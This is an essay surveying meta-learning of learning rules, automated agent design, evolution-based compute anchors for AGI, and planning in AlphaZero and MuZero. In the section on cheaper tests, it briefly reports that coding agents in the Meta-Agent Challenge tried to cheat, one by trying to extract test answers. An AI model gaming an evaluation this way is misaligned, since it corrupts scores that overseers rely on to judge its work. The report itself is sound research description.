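In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and the learning rule has to assign credit for those rewards to the right actions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a rule that was meta-learned in toy environments and also worked, to some degree, on Atari video games. In 2025, Google DeepMind's DiscoRL matched or outperformed the best hand-written rules on several benchmarks.

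*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a learning rule that is itself a neural network. The rule takes in an agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets for those outputs to move toward. Besides choosing actions, each agent makes some predictions with no preassigned meaning, so the search can discover new quantities worth predicting. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn with the same rule. The outer process measures how well they perform and differentiates through their updates to improve the rule. It does this while the agents are still learning, so a single adjustment doesn't require a complete training run.

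The search for Disco103, a version that learned from 103 environments, used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, according to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*. That is about 170 core-months, much less than VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months, though the units aren't quite the same. The search for an earlier version, Disco57, needed about 600 million steps of experience in each of 57 Atari games, or 34 billion in total.

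DiscoRL's results carried over to new tasks better than VeLO's. Disco57 worked on two families of games that were absent from the search, and Disco103 performed well on three further games with very different observations and actions. The rules also worked for agents with many more parameters, and the rules improved as the researchers added environments to the search.

Gaspard trained agents with Disco103 on six tasks, and they did better than agents trained with DQN, a hand-written algorithm from 2015, on only two. Gaspard's Disco103 agents were far smaller than DiscoRL's and trained for much less time, so the test covers only part of the range in which people might use the rule. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the open question of how such a rule performs when an agent's teammates are learning at the same time, since the search took place in single-agent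 environments, which have no teammates.

### Programs written by language models

An agent built on a language model includes a program that calls the model, runs tools and combines the answers. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced in 2024, a language model writes these programs. In each round it reads the earlier programs and their scores, then writes a new one, which the system tests and adds to the collection. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms in a similar way, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine a coding agent rewrites its own code. The search space includes anything a program can do, but each inner run can be short because scoring a proposal means running a program on some test problems, without training a network.

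El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, examined whether such a search repays its cost. They started with seven hand-designed agents. In every round, a language model wrote a new agent, revised and debugged it, and the system scored it on a set of training questions. The researchers compared three versions of the search, which differed in what the model saw before writing:

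- In the cumulative version, as in ADAS, the model saw all earlier agents and their scores.
- In the parallel version, it saw only the seven original agents, so no round could learn from another.
- In the evolutionary version, it saw the seven best agents so far.

They ran each version three times on four sets of questions, which covered reading comprehension (DROP), mathematics in several languages (MGSM), general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). From each run they took the agent with the best training score and tested it on new questions. The table gives the average test scores in percent.

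| Questions | Best original agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The model designed worse agents when given all the earlier ones than when given none. Giving it only the best ones raised training scores, but the average on new questions was no higher than in the parallel version, which writes many agents independently and keeps the best. The outer process therefore gained little from earlier designs. The designed agents also tended to answer the same questions correctly, so keeping several and sending each question to the most suitable one offered limited benefit.

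To judge whether the search pays off, El and colleagues compared the cost of a correct answer. Suppose the original agent costs c₀ per question and answers a share p₀ correctly, while the designed agent costs c₁ and answers a share p₁ correctly. If the search cost D, the designed agent gives cheaper correct answers once the number of questions n satisfies

n > D / (c₀p₁/p₀ − c₁).

This requires c₁/c₀ to be smaller than p₁/p₀, meaning that the computation per question must rise by a smaller factor than the accuracy. Otherwise, the search never saves as much computation as it uses, however many questions there are.

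With the parallel version, the search broke even at about 15,000 questions on both DROP and MMLU. It did not break even at any scale on the other two datasets or with the other two versions, because the designed agents cost more to run than the original ones. On DROP, the parallel version's agents answered 12% more questions correctly than the original agent, so to break even they had to cost less than 12% more per question. On MGSM they answered 35% more correctly and still never broke even, so by the same arithmetic they cost at least a third more per question. A cheaper search would lower D and therefore the break-even point on DROP and MMLU, but it wouldn't help on MGSM.

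The calculation treats all correct answers as interchangeable, which suits tasks where wrong answers are easy to recognize and retry. When a mistake has serious consequences, a more accurate agent can be worth using even if it needs more computation per correct answer.

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the designer much more freedom. It asked coding agents to build an agent for each of five kinds of task within 12 or 24 hours. The language model inside the finished agent was fixed, and the coding agents could test their drafts on practice problems. The finished agents' average score beat a human-designed baseline in only five of 39 combinations of coding agent and task, and in one of those five by just 0.2 percentage points. Results also varied a lot between runs. On science questions, the agents Claude Sonnet 4.6 built scored 56.5%, 58.5% and zero.

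These results are already dated, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and each release can make a large difference. On tasks in a computer terminal, Claude Opus 4.6 built agents that averaged 26%, compared with 33% for the best human-designed agent. Its successor, Opus 4.7, took 46% less time to build agents that averaged 39%.

### Cheaper tests and better proposals

A designer can reduce the compute a nested search takes by using less compute per test or by needing fewer proposals. Designers usually reduce the compute per test by replacing the real task with a small proxy. This works only if proposals that do well on the proxy also do well on the real task.

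Celo2 shows that a proxy can be very small. Its results carried over from tiny images to a language model because it searched only for the direction of a normalized step, which apparently depends little on model size. The best learning rate and its schedule do depend on size, and Celo2 leaves both to the user. Its predecessor, Celo, learned these too and failed on large tasks.

GREMLIN had less success. Gaspard replaced DiscoRL's human-designed games with sixteen games generated by random neural networks, each lasting 128 steps. The search took about 616 GPU-hours and 225 million steps. On the generated games, the learned rule brought agents most of the way from random play to the level of DQN. It also beat an untrained rule on all six human-designed tasks, but didn't match DQN on any of them. In a spacecraft-landing game, the average score was −185 with the untrained rule, 47 with the learned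 one and 188 with DQN. The generated games give a reward at every step, so they may offer little practice at tasks where the reward comes only after a long build-up. The short search may also explain the weaker results, and a single run isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Proxies can also mislead a search for programs. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, had language models design solvers for 3-SAT, a puzzle in which many true-or-false variables must satisfy a list of conditions. A solver that is fast with 100 variables may be slow with more than 1,000, but testing every design on large puzzles would take too much computation. Their system therefore gave every design a quick test first, and only the higher-ranked ones a more demanding test. The search produced 414 designs. On puzzles with 2,560 variables, a size larger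 than any the original search had reached, the leading design needed a median of 655,000 steps. The tuned original solver had solved fewer than half of these puzzles after 25 million steps, so its median was more than 38 times as high.

The outcome depended a lot on luck, though. In a follow-up experiment, two searches used the same fixed scoring rule, but one produced solvers that could handle 2,560 variables and the other produced solvers that could handle 640. A fair estimate of the compute needed has to include the searches that achieve little.

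A search may also raise a design's score without improving the design. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, an auditing program flagged five runs for attempts to cheat, including one in which GPT-5.3-Codex tried to extract the answers. The researchers had isolated the answers well enough that no attempt raised a score, but such precautions add to the resources needed for testing.

The number of proposals a search needs depends on how it generates them. Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, used random mutation to evolve networks of 70 neurons that learn simple memory tasks from rewards. The search had three nested loops. It ran for 1,000 generations of 1,000 networks, and each network had 400 trials to learn its task, or 400 million trials in total. The evolved networks could learn a task that had never come up during evolution.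 But random mutation is an inefficient way to generate proposals. Each network has 4,900 connections with two evolvable numbers each, or 9,800 numbers in all. A random change to that many numbers typically has only about 1% of its length in the most useful direction, so the outer process must average over many mutations to find that direction.

A language model can instead propose changes based on knowledge of similar problems. The 3-SAT search tested 414 programs, while Miconi's tested a million networks, but the problems are too different for a direct comparison. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2025) compares ways of searching for learning rules and notes a severe lack of earlier comparisons.

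The Meta-Agent Challenge offers some indirect evidence that good proposals matter more than many tests. The number of times a coding agent tested its drafts had little relation to its final score, while longer gaps between tests and a longer total running time correlated with better scores. These are only correlations, and stronger models may both work longer and write better programs.

Informed proposals tend to stay close to what the language model has learned. Random mutation lacks this bias, so it may find designs that a language model would never generate, if there is enough compute to run the trials it needs. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the best agents for reasoning tasks all used familiar techniques, such as sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. The best agents for software tasks were simple loops that called a few tools.

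## Could an evolution-like search produce a general agent?

The searches described so far targeted either one part of a learner, such as its update rule, or a program wrapped around an existing model. A more ambitious project would search for a whole general agent, one that can become good at an unfamiliar subject, as people do. Researchers often call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI). Evolution is the only search known to have produced a general intelligence from scratch, so the computation it used gives a first idea of what such a project might need.

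### How much compute evolution used

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that transforms the world economy. One of the report's six comparisons with biology, the evolution anchor, assumes that training would need as much computation as evolution has performed since the first neurons, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes the calculation. Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second, and assumed that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Multiplying these figures gives 10⁴¹ FLOP, which would take a billion machines, each performing one petaFLOP per second, about 3 billion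 years.

A single human life takes far less computation than evolution. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives 10²⁴ FLOP as Cotra's median estimate for a brain's first 30 years. That much computation would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Evolution's total is 10¹⁷ times as large.

Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only neurons. Sempere objects that neurons need something to respond to, so anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate a world as well. The extra computation depends on how many creatures can share a world. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Running one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds would add almost nothing to Cotra's figure, but giving every creature its own copy would raise the total to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

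*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt from a 2023 mentorship programme, collects rival estimates and adds two new ones. Some of these estimates are based on how much computation could have been powered by the energy the Earth has received from the Sun.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|
| All neurons since the first animals (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
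| The same, with an allowance for luck | up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Sunlight, converted at the physical limit of efficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
| Sunlight, converted as efficiently as a human brain | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Sunlight, converted as efficiently as a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |

The allowance for luck is there because we could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. If that outcome is rare, a rerun might fail many times before it succeeded. The sunlight figures are upper bounds, and two of them are lower than Cotra's best guess, but a factor of five is small when the estimates span twenty orders of magnitude.

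*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that Cotra's report had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. Even if effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would take 17 years to get from one lifetime's computation to evolution's, so rerunning evolution is out of reach for now. But these estimates are for one very wasteful search, and Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. A search designed by an engineer might need far less computation.

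### Byrnes's case for human design

Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that people are unlikely to build AGI through such a search, even an improved one. The argument concerns projects that meet three conditions:

- People run an outer process that searches for an inner algorithm.
- The outer process does most of the design work, so the programmers may have no idea how the inner algorithm learns.
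- The inner algorithm is the AGI. It can go on building new knowledge after the outer process has stopped.

Byrnes finds any two of these plausible together, but not all three. For example, automated tuning of a few settings leaves most of the design to people. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to program code and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run, so that engineers take the role of evolution.

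Byrnes thinks automated design suits algorithms that need so little computation that a search can run them millions of times, and that are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, because it runs in milliseconds and has to capture what every kind of truck looks like. A learning algorithm meets neither. One run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and people can work out and write down the few general principles it rests on, such as following a gradient.

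Slow trials also limit how much information the outer process gets. A child takes years to learn how the world works, and early versions of an AGI would barely work at all. Byrnes therefore guesses that a trial that starts from nothing would last weeks or months, and possibly more than a year. Suppose a laboratory tests one design a month and keeps it if it beats the last one. Each yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information, so ten years of testing yield at most 120 bits. Testing 100 designs at a time and keeping only the best yields at most 6.6 bits a month, or about 800 bits in ten years, which is enough to specify about 100 characters of program code. With trials this slow, programmers would look at why each run failed and fix the design themselves.

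In a reply beneath the essay, Byrnes applied the same reasoning to a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that rediscovered temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard rule for learning from rewards. The search chose among fewer than 2¹⁰⁴ formulas, so it contributed at most 104 bits. People wrote the surrounding program, which was probably thousands of lines long, and made sure the options included TD learning.

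Byrnes also expects a learner hidden inside a network to run slowly. A network of a given layout performs nearly the same matrix multiplications whatever its weights are. If the hidden algorithm needs to sort a list, the network must imitate sorting with matrix multiplications, which takes far more computation than running a sorting program on the same chip. Byrnes thinks the slowdown could reach many orders of magnitude, because an AGI probably needs several different kinds of calculation.

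Finally, the outer process and the inner algorithm would each have to build an understanding of the world, which is the project's hardest problem. The outer process would do this during training, and the inner algorithm would do it afterwards by different means.

### Five ways to acquire knowledge

How much force these objections have depends on where the agent's knowledge comes from. Byrnes distinguishes five cases.

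| Case | Where the knowledge comes from | Byrnes's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outer process keeps changing the inner one while the system is in use | Likely, but the inner algorithm is not an AGI by itself |
| 2 | The inner algorithm starts from nothing in every trial | This is how evolution made brains, and the trials are too slow |
| 3 | The inner algorithm could start from nothing, but engineers carry its knowledge over from one version to the next | Plausible, but people must design the store of knowledge |
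| 4 | People build the starting knowledge | People must again design how the system stores it |
| 5 | The outer process builds the starting knowledge, and the inner algorithm extends it alone | Possible but unlikely |

The argument about slow trials applies only to case 2. Byrnes's objections to case 5 are that the hidden learner is inefficient, that everything has to be solved twice, and that training can reward knowledge instead of learning. For example, a model trained to read a biology textbook and answer questions can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing its contents. The more it knows at the start, the less training rewards the ability to learn.

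Byrnes called this case, the closest of the five to large language models, the weakest link in the analysis. Byrnes granted that training had given GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a lot of knowledge and some ability to figure things out, but held that it couldn't keep extending that knowledge without further training. Byrnes did not expect GPT-3's successors to become AGI, but expected that if they did, it would be through case 1, with training continuing while the model was in use.

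### How much one outer step can learn

The count of 120 bits applies to an outer process that receives only a final score from each run. Gradient descent gets much more information from each run, because every step produces a number for each parameter. Many of these numbers are noisy or redundant, but together they carry far more than one bit. Byrnes accepts this for ordinary training, and notes that AlphaStar, a system that learned to play StarCraft, drew on gigabytes of information.

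The argument depends on whether gradients remain available when the thing being designed is itself a learner. The search behind DiscoRL showed that they do, because it differentiated through its agents' updates. Byrnes still put ambitious searches for learning algorithms at around 100 bits in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). That estimate fits the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues, but it is much too low for DiscoRL, whose rule is a whole neural network. However, people wrote the program around that rule, so DiscoRL only partly meets the condition that the outer process does most of the design.

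A trial also doesn't have to start from nothing. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights only slightly, so the network keeps most of what it learned in earlier steps. Developers likewise start reinforcement learning from a pretrained language model. Byrnes argued that carrying knowledge over would require people to design how the system stores it. People designed the layers and the list of weights, but gradient descent determined what the weights represent. Engineers can therefore preserve a network's knowledge without understanding how the network organizes it.

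### Learning from the context

A language model can also learn from the text in its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a user defines an invented word, the model can then use it correctly. No programmer wrote the procedure by which the model learns this way. *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (2023) describes in-context learning as an ability that large language models exhibit after training on massive collections of text.

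Ordinary training rewards this ability because every document contains something new, such as the names in a story or the terms defined in a contract. A network that learns these from the first page predicts the second page better, even if its weights already store a great deal of knowledge. This partly resolves the conflict Byrnes saw between knowing and learning.

Training also found a learning process without restarting a learner and waiting months for it to develop. Each inner run is one pass through a training text, so nesting adds almost no computation, and a text of 8,000 tokens gives the outer process thousands of predictions to score.

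Researchers have also trained models directly for this ability. *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* applies meta-learning to continual learning, in which a model must learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) does something similar on image benchmarks. Its comparison with methods that start from pretrained models showed that the approach still needed to be scaled up.

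The main disagreement now is over how far learning from the context can go. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens current models to people with amnesia, because they lose whatever they learn in a conversation when it ends. Byrnes's 2026 essay goes further and argues that a longer context wouldn't be enough. Its standard for learning is what a person does over 20 years in a new career, or what the game-playing program AlphaZero does over a million games against itself, where the learner changes permanently and each new idea builds on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks that a network with fixed weights cannot reproduce what another learning algorithm does over millions of weight updates, and that the only practical way to get that result is to run the updates.

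In a discussion of the essay, Byrnes proposed training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model would not be able to build on the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires already understanding matrices, and each such step uses up some of the network's layers. For the next token, the model processes the textbooks again with the same weights and the same number of layers, so in Byrnes's view it never gets further.

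A commenter replied that the model could write an explanation of matrices suited to its own way of reading. Later passes could process that explanation in their first layers and use the remaining layers for eigenvectors, so the number of steps would grow with the length of the text. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook. Nobody has run the experiment, and the outcome probably depends on how well training teaches a model to write explanations for its own use.

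### What GPT's successors can do

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, already do a lot with fixed weights. As agents, they also keep notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) describes models that store memories as text and, when the context fills up, summarize their work and continue from the summary. Newer models do this better, though Kimi K2.5 still tends to bring up old notes where they aren't relevant.

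Such agents can complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours. A commenter cited this as evidence of learning, and Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do these tasks by recombining familiar ideas. Byrnes wrote in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025) that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, but warned that this might soon change. AI systems have since proved several. These results don't show that a model could build up a new field over decades, because a proof can combine known ideas in a new way. But they do show that models can do original work at the frontier of a subject without the kind of learning that building a field would require.

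The 2021 essay gave little reason to expect this much from models whose weights stay fixed in use. If we count today's best models as general agents, they come close to meeting all three of Byrnes's conditions. Gradient descent found most of their abilities, and it does not run while they answer questions. Someone who thinks a general agent must be capable of open-ended learning would say that the third condition is still unmet. Byrnes takes that position in his 2026 essay, but he explicitly does not conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence.

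The two routes can also be combined. The model by Tandon and colleagues keeps training as it reads, so it adds knowledge to its weights during use, as in Byrnes's case 1. The outer process supplies its starting knowledge, as in case 5. People wrote the update rule, which fits Byrnes's expectation that lasting learning will come from an algorithm that someone programmed.

### Does a hidden learner run slowly?

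Neither side has measured the penalty that Byrnes expects for hidden learners. A commenter on the 2021 essay argued that it should be well under tenfold, because engineers can choose a network layout that suits their chips, and the network then learns during training to use the operations that run fast. If one layout suits sorting and another suits some other task, a chip with room for both needs at most twice the hardware.

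Some of the mismatch has also gone away. Byrnes pointed out that the attention layers of a Transformer perform the same operation as a certain kind of Hopfield network, a model of associative memory, so a Transformer can efficiently run an algorithm that needs this operation. An agent that has to sort a long list can call a sorting program instead of imitating one with its weights. The penalty may still be large for calculations that happen thousands of times within a single answer, because calling a program each time would take too long.

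A slow learner can still be competitive if nobody has a faster one. Byrnes compares it with the same learning algorithm worked out by hand, but so far no team has written a learning algorithm by hand that has the general abilities of a large language model.

The same commenter thought weak progress in meta-learning justified modestly changing the forecast for a search that leaves all the design to the outer process. Such a search might take 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸. Both numbers are rough guesses, but even the higher one is a hundred million times smaller than Cotra's estimate for evolution.

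### Why evolution wasted so much

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains where much of evolution's computation went. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities. People who predict it often point to humans, whose achievements grew rapidly within a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. They expect training to produce a fast inner learner that overtakes the training process, as human learning overtook evolution.

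Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, after which evolution makes a single small change to the genome. In most species, everything an animal learned is lost when it dies, but humans pass on knowledge through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives, Pope calculates, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

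On this account, humans leapt ahead because they stopped throwing away nearly all of their learning. AI developers have no waste of that size to recover. They put most of their compute into one large run and use small runs to plan it, rather than running a billion inner steps, deleting the result and adjusting the design once. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

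Pope also cites MAML, which searches for good starting weights. MAML used 10 to 40 times as much compute in its inner loop as in its outer loop, but a later paper reported about the same performance with almost all of the inner loop removed. The model by Tandon and colleagues did rely on its inner loop, so that result doesn't hold for every nested method. But the loop was short, so this model still supports Pope's broader claim that developers have no reason to copy evolution's extreme ratio.

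*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) calls Pope's account of evolution misleading, including the claim that other animals pass on information only through their genes. The objection matters for explaining why humans advanced so quickly, but less for the engineering comparison, since training doesn't delete the learner after each step either way.

In a 2025 essay, Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it. But he criticized Pope for concentrating on how people transmit ideas, because progress also requires selecting the good ideas and building on them without limit. Byrnes judged that the public models of January 2025 did not do this to any significant degree. A model could identify a mistake within a conversation, but it couldn't remove the underlying error from its weights.

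### Training on chains of thought

Reasoning models have revived the comparison with evolution. Developers train them by having a language model write long chains of thought, checking the final answers, and adjusting the weights to make successful chains more likely. Pope's conditions for repeating evolution's leap were that an inner process has its own objective and does billions of times as much optimization as the outer process, without supervision. A commenter on Pope's essay suggested that training reasoning models comes close to meeting these conditions.

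Another commenter pointed out two differences. The weight update can draw on everything the model wrote in the chain, whereas evolution cannot write what an animal saw into its genome. Each new chain also starts from a trained model, while each animal has to learn about the world from scratch. The ratio is also much smaller, since a chain of 100,000 tokens has about 12,000 times fewer steps than the 1.2 billion updates in Pope's human generation, and writing a token doesn't change the weights.

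Byrnes's point about information still applies here. If the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, a chain of 100,000 tokens yields at most one bit, whereas predicting the same number of tokens in ordinary text gives the outer process 100,000 separate results to learn from. Reinforcement learning can still work because pretraining has already given the model most of what it needs, including the ability to solve some of the problems by chance. A randomly initialized network would almost never produce a correct answer, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

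The shortage gets worse as tasks get longer. A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argued that reinforcement learning would eventually teach a model to keep learning if high rewards depended on it. But the commenter called the method very costly and noted a lack of open-ended environments where a model can't cheat to get rewards. If each training task lasted a month and ended in a single score, the outer process would again get only one bit a month from each copy of the model. Developers could avoid this shortage by scoring intermediate steps or running very many copies at once.

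## Look-ahead planning inside an agent and inside its training

Designers run the searches described so far before an agent goes into use. An agent can also search while it acts. To do this, it needs a model of the world, a procedure that predicts what happens after a given action in a given situation. The agent uses the model to predict where possible sequences of actions lead, scores the situation at the end of each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best score. In chess, the rules supply the model, but a robot usually has to learn at least part of its model from experience.

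### How fast the tree of options grows

To score a first move, a planner has to find the best second move, which requires finding the best third move, and so on, so planning d steps ahead is a nested search with d levels. With b options at each step, there are bᵈ possible sequences of d steps, and each level of the search multiplies the work by b.

A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means examining 30⁶ = 729 million lines. If scoring a line takes 10⁹ operations, a machine that performs one petaFLOP per second needs about 12 minutes to choose a single move.

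Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice. Suppose a chess program has found that move A leads to an even position, and then finds a reply to move B that captures the program's queen for nothing. B is worse than A whatever the other replies lead to, so the program can ignore them. If it always examines the best moves first, the number of lines falls to about 30³ = 27,000. Knowing the best order in advance would make the search unnecessary, so the real saving is smaller. The method also relies on having an opponent. Someone planning a trip makes the choice at every step, so no single bad reply rules out a whole branch.

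A learned policy can reduce the number further by suggesting a few promising moves in each position. If the planner keeps only three at each step, 3⁶ = 729 lines remain, and the same machine scores them in under a millisecond. However, the policy may omit the best move. If its three suggestions include the best move 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, all six moves of the best line survive only 74% of the time. The number of lines also still grows exponentially with depth, reaching 3.5 billion at 20 steps.

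Random outcomes make the tree wider. If each of the 30 actions can have 20 outcomes, there are 600⁶, or about 5 × 10¹⁶, possible lines over six steps.

When many lines lead to the same situation, the planner can store its results and reuse them. In a world with only 1,000 possible situations and no randomness, it can work out the best action in each situation with one step left, then with two steps left, and so on. Six steps take 1,000 × 30 × 6 = 180,000 predictions, and each further step adds only 30,000. But the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, so a room with 100 light switches has about 10³⁰ possible situations.

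### Planning without seeing everything

Storing results by situation also requires the agent to know which situation it is in. Researchers model planning without that knowledge as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The best action then depends on everything the agent has done and observed so far. If each of 30 actions can produce two observations, there are 60⁶, or about 47 billion, possible histories after six steps.

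Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning a limited number of steps ahead in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. This makes it at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP. But when the agent can see the situation, an algorithm can find the best plan in time polynomial in the number of situations. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a POMDP has a plan that succeeds with more than a given probability.

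These theorems concern exact answers to the hardest cases. They make it very unlikely that any planner could be both fast and optimal on every problem, but an agent can do well with plans that are good but not optimal. People often make useful plans without knowing everything about their situation.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that accurate models are often hard to learn, especially for systems with many variables, nonlinear responses or some randomness. A planner also feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, so errors accumulate quickly, as *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) points out. If an error grows by 20% at every step, an initial error of 1 millimetre becomes about 6 millimetres after 10 steps and about 9 metres after 50, even if the model makes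 no new errors.

Searching more widely can make matters worse, because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, and that score may be high partly because of error. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and each predicted score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of ten plans is overrated by 1.5 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by 3.2.

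Most practical planners therefore carry out only the first action or the first few, observe the result, and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Each observation replaces a predicted situation with the real one, so errors build up only within a single plan. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this as a common but partial solution, since a bad prediction can still lead to a bad first action.

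Replanning with a fixed look-ahead also makes computation grow linearly with the length of a task, instead of exponentially. With three options per step, a complete plan for 100 steps would require examining 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, sequences of actions. Planning six steps ahead at each of the 100 steps requires examining 100 × 729 = 72,900. But a planner that looks six steps ahead misses anything that happens later, unless its score for the situation at step six reflects what is likely to follow. Agents usually have to learn the function that estimates this, called a value function.

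### The AlphaZero loop

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned both a policy and a value function by playing Go against itself. AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In both systems, one neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs a fixed number of simulations. Each one follows a path through the positions examined so far, always taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions found beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits.
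2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path. This procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search.
3. The program chooses its move according to how often the simulations visited each option.
4. After the game, gradient descent brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's visit shares, and its value estimate closer to the actual result.

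Training reduces the error (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the game's result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of search visits to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. The search usually picks stronger moves than the network does alone, so the network improves by imitating it. The next search then starts from better guesses.

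Producing each training example takes a lot of computation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in a three-day run, with 1,600 simulations per move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the simulations required around 1.6 × 10¹² passes through the network. Gradient descent processed 1.4 billion positions, equivalent to about 4 billion passes by the rule of thumb that training on a position takes three times as much computation as a single pass. Searching therefore took more than 300 times as much computation as adjusting the weights.

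AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play the training games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

A second version of AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network, trained for 40 days to imitate its own search, but the network still played far worse without search. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. If the rating formula holds across such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. The next section discusses how much of a search's benefit a network can retain.

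The learned policy also made the search highly selective. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while the champion program Stockfish examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. Each position AlphaZero examined required a pass through a large network, so the lower count doesn't mean it used less computation. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, so the match did not compare them at equal compute.

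### Learning the model as well

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out where a move leads. Its successor, MuZero, learns a model to use in place of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and produces the next hidden state and the expected reward. The third produces move probabilities and a value from any hidden state. Training follows real sequences of actions for five steps and corrects the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities at each step. The model never has to predict what the screen will look like, so it can leave out details that don't matter to the choice of action.

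MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. In Go, search with its learned model matched search with the exact rules, even at 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as during training. In Atari, the average score rose only slightly as the number of simulations increased, levelled off at around 100, and then declined a little. A single simulation, which amounts to following the policy, already gave good results.

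*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports a similar contrast. More simulations improved play in Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already had a perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the agent ran thousands of simulations, possibly because errors in the predicted values accumulated.

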